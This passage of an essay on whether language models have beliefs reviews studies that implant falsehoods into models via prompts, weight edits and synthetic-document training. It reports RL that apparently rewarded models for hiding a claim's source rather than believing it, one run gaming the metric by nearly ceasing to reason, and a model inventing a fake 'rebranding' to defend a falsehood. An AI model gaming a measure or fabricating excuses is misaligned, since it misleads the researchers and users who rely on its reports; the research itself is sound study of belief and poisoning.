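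Across four families of models, this method correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. But the attribute the models named as mattering most matched the method's answer only 61 per cent of the time. Their answers were not random, since when one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, they almost never named it. The models choose systematically but have limited ability to say what drives their choices, a pattern Freedman and Toni call "superficial belief".

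Some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimated weights, particularly when two attributes contribute almost equally. Either way, the result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a model could have a stable estimate of whether a patient is ill and still be wrong about what led to its decision, as people often are about their own.

Incoherent probabilities are a more direct problem for attributing beliefs. Freedman and Toni cite their own 2025 finding that models' reported degrees of belief, or credences, break basic rules of probability. Someone would break such a rule by saying that rain is 70 per cent likely and no rain is 50 per cent likely. Smolin and Wilder cite other studies, which found that models contradict themselves when the same problem is framed differently, or act in ways that don't fit their stated confidence.

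People break these rules too. They may judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, or say that an event is 60 per cent likely and then refuse a bet at favourable odds. We usually suppose that they have trouble turning a vague belief into a number, or that they dislike risk, not that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results support a similar explanation for some weaker models. These models' decisions depended on z however the problem was presented, but they often needed a higher z to take a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model tested for it.

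So inconsistency counts against belief when it is bad enough that we can no longer predict what the system will do by attributing the belief to it. By that standard, the strongest models in the study do well. It would be fairer to compare the models with doctors given the same 16 prompts than with an ideal that neither group meets.

### Do coherence norms apply to a language model?

A contradiction is a fault in a person, but not obviously in a language model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational from the arational in *Are Language Models Rational?* Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a norm that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

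They argue that language models that have only learned to predict text are arational, even if their internal states represent the world. On their view, a state is a belief because it would be defective if it were false. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a purely predictive model are supposed to help it predict its training text, so a false state that improves prediction is not defective. That text is full of contradictions, so there is no reason to require the model to be consistent either.

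Later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire the function of being true. Consistency then matters, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that training the model on text selected for its truth, or connecting it to a camera in a suitable way, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that raters may reward only what the raters themselves believe.

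This argument may prove too much, because a false state that helped an animal reproduce would also be fulfilling its function by the standard of natural selection. Most people would still say that the animal's beliefs are supposed to be true, because beliefs usually help by guiding action according to the facts. If so, a state that helps a purely predictive model by tracking the facts might also be supposed to be true. The disagreement is about whether a state's function depends only on the final goal of training or also on how the state contributes to that goal.

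To apply norms to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a proposition p by its answers to the question whether p is the case:

credence in p = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and similar answers, 0.2 to "no" and similar answers, and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which excludes the evasive replies. The definition does not assume that credences are coherent, so researchers can use it to test whether they are. It fails for a model that lies, because it relies on the model's answers being sincere.

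The philosopher James Joyce proved a result that explains why a system that aims at truth should have coherent credences. One can measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Compare credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain with coherent credences of 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
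|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Lower scores are better, so the coherent credences are closer to the truth whatever the weather. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has this advantage.

It is hard to test whether a model meets the norm. A model trained for truthfulness has first learned from inconsistent text, so its contradictions could be failures of rationality or faithful copies of contradictions in that text. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these causes by training new models on artificial text in which researchers control the amount of contradiction. They report that in a related experiment, the models' probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text.

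### Must an internal reading answer to behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't identify beliefs on their own, because states other than beliefs could meet the same standards. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it. An accepted claim can be true, fit with other accepted claims and guide what someone does. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake, so the lawyer may well lock up her valuables before the client visits her at home. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe a model's behaviour across varied conversations, tasks and tools before they can interpret what they find inside it.

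They support this with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and researchers used to study them by applying signals to the whole fish. Researchers later observed the fish catching prey and found that prey produce much more local signals. When researchers applied local signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

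Representationalists can reply that behaviour is ambiguous too. A model that says something false may be mistaken or lying, and the difference might be visible only in its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, who concentrate on internal representations, consider the evidence about models' dispositions to act inconclusive, while Herrmann and Levinstein stress that researchers have much better access to a model's internal states than to a person's. The contrast between internal and behavioural evidence was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because models now search the web and carry out tasks with other software, which gives researchers far more behaviour to study. But representationalists never proposed to ignore behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a state to guide what the model does, and Friedman and Duede's cases suggest how demanding tests of that standard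 need to be.

Smolin and Wilder's prompts varied how serious a mistake would be, and for the strongest models a single z predicted the decisions whatever the stakes. The models behaved as if they kept the same estimate of the patient's illness and changed only how much confidence they required before acting, which is more like belief than acceptance. But the stakes were imaginary, and the study did not examine activations. Researchers could vary the stakes while reading a truth direction from the activations, to see whether that reading is equally stable.

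### Who is the believer?

If a language model has beliefs, they might belong to the trained model, to one conversation with it, or to a character it plays. The same trained model can hold many conversations at once and reach different conclusions in them. Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. The hardware is a poor candidate because one machine can serve many conversations, and a single conversation can move between machines.

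Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs vary between runs of the same model. They had a model reason about the same case five times, then asked it five times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. In the two models they tested this way, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, about half of the variation in answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decision. It seems reasonable to attribute a belief that runs share, such as that Paris is in France, to the trained model, and one that varies between runs, such as a suspicion about one Werewolf player, to the run in which it arose.

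A model can write as a doctor, a pirate or someone who thinks the Earth is flat, so the beliefs it expresses may belong only to a character. The helpful assistant that most users meet may be another such character. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues recommended describing chatbots as role-playing, so that people could use words like "believes" as they do for characters in fiction. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers a stronger version of this view, in which the model has no mental states and the beliefs attributed to it are make-believe. Some of what models write about themselves resembles fiction. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

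Shevlin replies that a role normally requires a player. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor, who has real beliefs and intentions, means to portray anger. If a language model has no mental states, something else must explain why its characters behave so predictably. It might assemble them from fragments of human writing, much as players of the Surrealists' game "exquisite corpse" produced a picture or story that none of them had planned. Shevlin thinks this explanation suits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web and respond to new information. Shevlin prefers to attribute belief-like and desire-like states to language models to a limited degree.

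A player might not share the character's beliefs. An actor with a script can play a doctor without knowing any medicine, but an actor who improvised and kept diagnosing new patients correctly would need to know medicine. Similarly, role-play is a good explanation of what Claude said about its blazer, but we still need to explain how a model playing an expert gets new cases right.

When a model plays a character who thinks the Earth is flat, an interpretationist can attribute that belief to the character, since doing so predicts the conversation. A representationalist could check how the model's truth direction responds to "The Earth is flat" while the character defends it. If the direction still classifies the sentence as false, the model resembles an actor whose own beliefs differ from the character's. If it classifies the sentence as true, the model may have taken on the character's belief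 for the length of the conversation, or the direction may only track what is true within the story, as a reader of a novel keeps track of events without believing that they happened.

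## When training implants a falsehood, does the model believe it?

Training might teach a model to say things it does not believe, just as a model playing a character may defend a flat Earth without believing in it. This is hard to check with ordinary facts, because a model has usually read most of their consequences too. Researchers can instead train a model on a falsehood they choose, so that they control what it has read about it. Suppose they train a model to say that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. A model that believed this would also answer many other questions differently. For instance, if hotter ovens wear out sooner, it should budget more for repairs, which a model that had only learned to repeat the number would have no reason to do.

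### Three ways to implant a falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. For each, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and some implications. They sorted the falsehoods into four classes, two of which depend on the model's cutoff, the date when its original training text ends.

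| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | In 2025, President Trump abandoned his "Liberation Day" tariffs within days |

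They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
- **Direct edits:** an algorithm called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that a subject led to a new object, such as from the ideal cake temperature to 450 °F. This is close to replacing a single associative link.
- **Synthetic documents:** another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the falsehood as true. The researchers trained Llama further on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

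Training on synthetic documents can also create associations that are not beliefs. In an early version of the method, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. When the researchers asked models what they had recently learned, the models named the implanted topic about as often whether the researchers described the information as true or false. A mere association would produce this result. The researchers reduced the problem by starting each document with a fixed marker that the model did not have to predict. The implanted facts still influenced the models' other answers about as much as before, so the tendency to mention a topic is at least partly separate from whatever makes a model treat a claim as true.

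Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as the degree to which an implanted fact works like ordinary knowledge. They measure it by the fact's generality, its robustness, and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles that of genuine knowledge. These criteria overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief.

### Does the model use the falsehood?

To test generality, the researchers set tasks that depended on the falsehood without mentioning it. For the cake temperature, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate is the most indirect, because the temperature affects costs only through how long ovens last. A separate model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous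 answers.

Models with the falsehood in their prompt and models trained on synthetic documents usually applied it in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when it was egregious. Models with direct edits rarely applied it. The results for events after the cutoff are less informative because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, so even the original model often preferred the false version.

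A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the falsehood roughly as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it used the falsehood much less in indirect tasks. The paraphrases seem to have taught it something closer to a repeated phrase.

However, success on an indirect task does not always show that the model has drawn an inference. One model was trained on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, then asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. It cited the invented research to explain demand for the programmes, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and by $64,350. Nothing in the calculation depended on the falsehood. The answer is evidence that the model took the claim for granted, but much weaker evidence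 that the model reasoned from it. A better test would vary the implanted claim and check whether the estimate changes in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

### Does the model defend the falsehood?

To test how robust the implanted falsehoods were, the researchers told models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text that stated the falsehood, or had another model argue against it for four turns. One falsehood was that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment, which they in fact rejected. After a warning about false training, the model with the falsehood in its prompt gave the correct result, but the model trained on synthetic documents still wrote that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. Models trained on such documents generally kept their implanted claims, except the egregious ones.

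More reasoning before answering made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on six of the falsehoods. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but it still chose 450 °F. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases.

These models could have been pretending. To check, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It kept up the pretense well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to examine its answers critically. They then made up situations in which a false answer would cause harm. For subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the falsehood much more often than the model trained on documents, so the trained model was probably doing more than following an implicit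 instruction to play along.

Gravity was a harder case. The implanted law divides by the cube of the distance r instead of its square:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r³

Under the false law, doubling the distance would reduce the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The trained model used this law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when shown a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as false.

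The model had apparently kept its original knowledge, as an old association may survive extinction, and which law it used depended on the question. This makes it hard to say what the model believes. An interpretationist who says it believes the false law can predict its calculations but not its criticism, while one who says it believes the true law can predict only its criticism.

A rational believer might also be harder to convince of the false law, since it conflicts with much more of what physics students learn than a false election result would. The probability the original model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted fairly well how well training implanted it (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). But an account based on the strength of associations predicts the same, because a stronger old link should be harder to override. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception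 Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports mixed success with this kind of training, especially for implausible claims. It suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its content rather than on how the model acquired it.

### Do the activations resemble genuine knowledge?

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on statements about unrelated subjects and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. But the prompted models often abandoned these claims under pressure, so such a probe cannot distinguish a settled belief from a claim a model accepts for one conversation.

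The researchers also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for any direction in its activations that separated truths from falsehoods, including the implanted ones. They tested that direction on subjects left out of the fitting. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about an event after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

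Detecting an implanted falsehood with a probe does not show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on features that respond to whether something is normal or unusual. Another of its features responded to hypothetical scenarios, which is better evidence against belief because the model may represent some of the implanted claims as suppositions.

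### Training one model to accept any claim

Training on synthetic documents must be repeated for each new falsehood. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. During training, each document followed a tag containing the false claim it supported. They then tested the model with new claims in the tag.

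One of these claims was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model assumed the year was 2023, subtracted 1995 and answered 28. It had never trained on documents about this claim. But ordinary models can also answer questions about a claim in a prompt without believing it, as people can about a story. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer towards the "belief rate" only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt or tag, even in its written reasoning.

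Before training, the main model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions about new claims. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 false facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1.

This measure counts only answers that act on a claim without naming its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the claim in 30 per cent of its answers, but only 8 per cent of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Phrases like "the provided facts state" suggest that a model is following the prompt rather than recalling something it takes to be true, though naming a source is compatible with belief, as when someone says, "My doctor told me I have high blood pressure." After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on new claims about 90 per cent of the time, but it acted on them without citing the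 prompt at most 20 per cent of the time.

The trained model was also less likely to maintain the false claims when a user challenged them. The user first said that reliable sources contradicted the model, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite and told it to correct itself. The trained model maintained the false claim through both challenges in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single falsehood maintained it more often.

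### When training rewards the test result

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt anywhere, including in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This training raised the belief rate further, and the model now stood by its claims under push-back in 55 per cent of conversations.

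They warn that this result is harder to trust because they trained the model directly on one of their measures of belief. The model could earn the reward either by coming to believe the claim or by no longer saying where the claim came from. Critics who argue that training cannot favour beliefs over associations have a good case here.

The belief rate alone can make a failed run look like a complete success. In one run with a high learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 after it had almost stopped writing any reasoning, which left it little opportunity to mention the tag.

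Sutradhar and Roger also ran a test that is more trustworthy because it played no part in the reward. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, and counted how many of the ten strongest were words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after the original model read a claim in the tag, the average count was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After training on documents, before any reinforcement learning, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, so the model showed almost no internal sign of treating the false claims as false.

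But the training may have weakened that sign more generally. For another set of false statements, which were in the prompt but outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The count does seem to measure something relevant, because when challenged, the model was less likely to maintain claims with higher counts, though only after reinforcement learning.

Slocum and colleagues' study has a milder version of the same problem. They tried several variations of each method and kept the best performers, and this selection can also favour methods that produce high scores without belief. But they did not reward a model for passing their tests, and selection has far fewer chances to have this effect than training that adjusts the weights at every step.

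### Belief or stubbornness?

Resistance to pressure is not a sign of belief by itself, since habits can also persist even when they harm the animal. A rational believer should resist a bare denial or a poor argument but respond to good evidence:

| Explanation of the behaviour | After a poor argument | After good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rational belief | mostly unchanged | changes |
| Fixed verbal habit | unchanged | unchanged |
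| Agreement with the latest message | changes | changes |

In the debate about Kansas, the opposing model argued that a vote of 52 to 48 per cent was too close to change the law immediately. This is a poor argument, because a narrow majority is still a majority. In this case, at least, the model trained on documents responded more reasonably by maintaining its claim, while the prompted model conceded that its account was "problematic".

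Other cases look more like stubbornness. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, models often answered vaguely that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". One of Sutradhar and Roger's models, told that Apple's own website dates the company's founding to 1976 in Cupertino, replied that the confusion came from a 2006 rebranding, which the model had made up. People also invent excuses for their beliefs, so this one doesn't prove that the model lacked a belief, but it counts against the model's rationality.

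Models trained on synthetic documents were much more likely to give up an implanted falsehood when the contrary evidence was detailed, and often did so when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. Search results had more influence than the same account from a user, and a user's account had more influence the more authoritative it seemed. So the models had not simply learned fixed verbal habits. But false search results also strongly influenced the original model, to a similar degree for most kinds of fact. The revisions may therefore reflect a general tendency to follow authoritative text rather than a judgement about which account was better supported.

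During training, the models seemed much less sensitive to the quality of evidence. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, a model could easily tell from the notice that a document was unreliable. Yet the notices weakened the effect of training only for the egregious claims. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. Repetition seems to have changed the models' answers whether or not the documents were good evidence, as one would expect from conditioning. But this result concerns how the models learned and doesn't show what kind of state they acquired.

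One form of warning did work. When the model was trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the falsehood was true, it stopped giving false answers once the researchers removed the instruction. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role without changing how it normally answers. Blocking could also explain the result, because the instruction already made the false answers likely and so left little error to learn from. But blocking is probably not the whole explanation, since some of the ineffective notices also summarised the falsehood, which should have made the documents easier to predict too.

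Training models on a single falsehood also made them more likely to accept falsehoods about unrelated subjects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real. The original model assigned an average probability of 0.008 that they were. The average rose to 0.343 in models trained on one falsehood each, and to 0.116 in the model trained to accept claims in a tag. A false belief about cakes is no reason to believe in orrenite, so the training did more than add one belief.

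Researchers could test whether a model revises an implanted belief rationally by giving it contrary evidence that varies in quality but not in length or tone. For the cake temperature, one simulated search might return a careful comparison of cakes baked at 350 °F and 450 °F, while another might return an article written just as confidently but with no measurements. A rational believer should respond more to the comparison. It should then change the temperature in its recipe and also revise related estimates, such as what bakeries spend on repairs.
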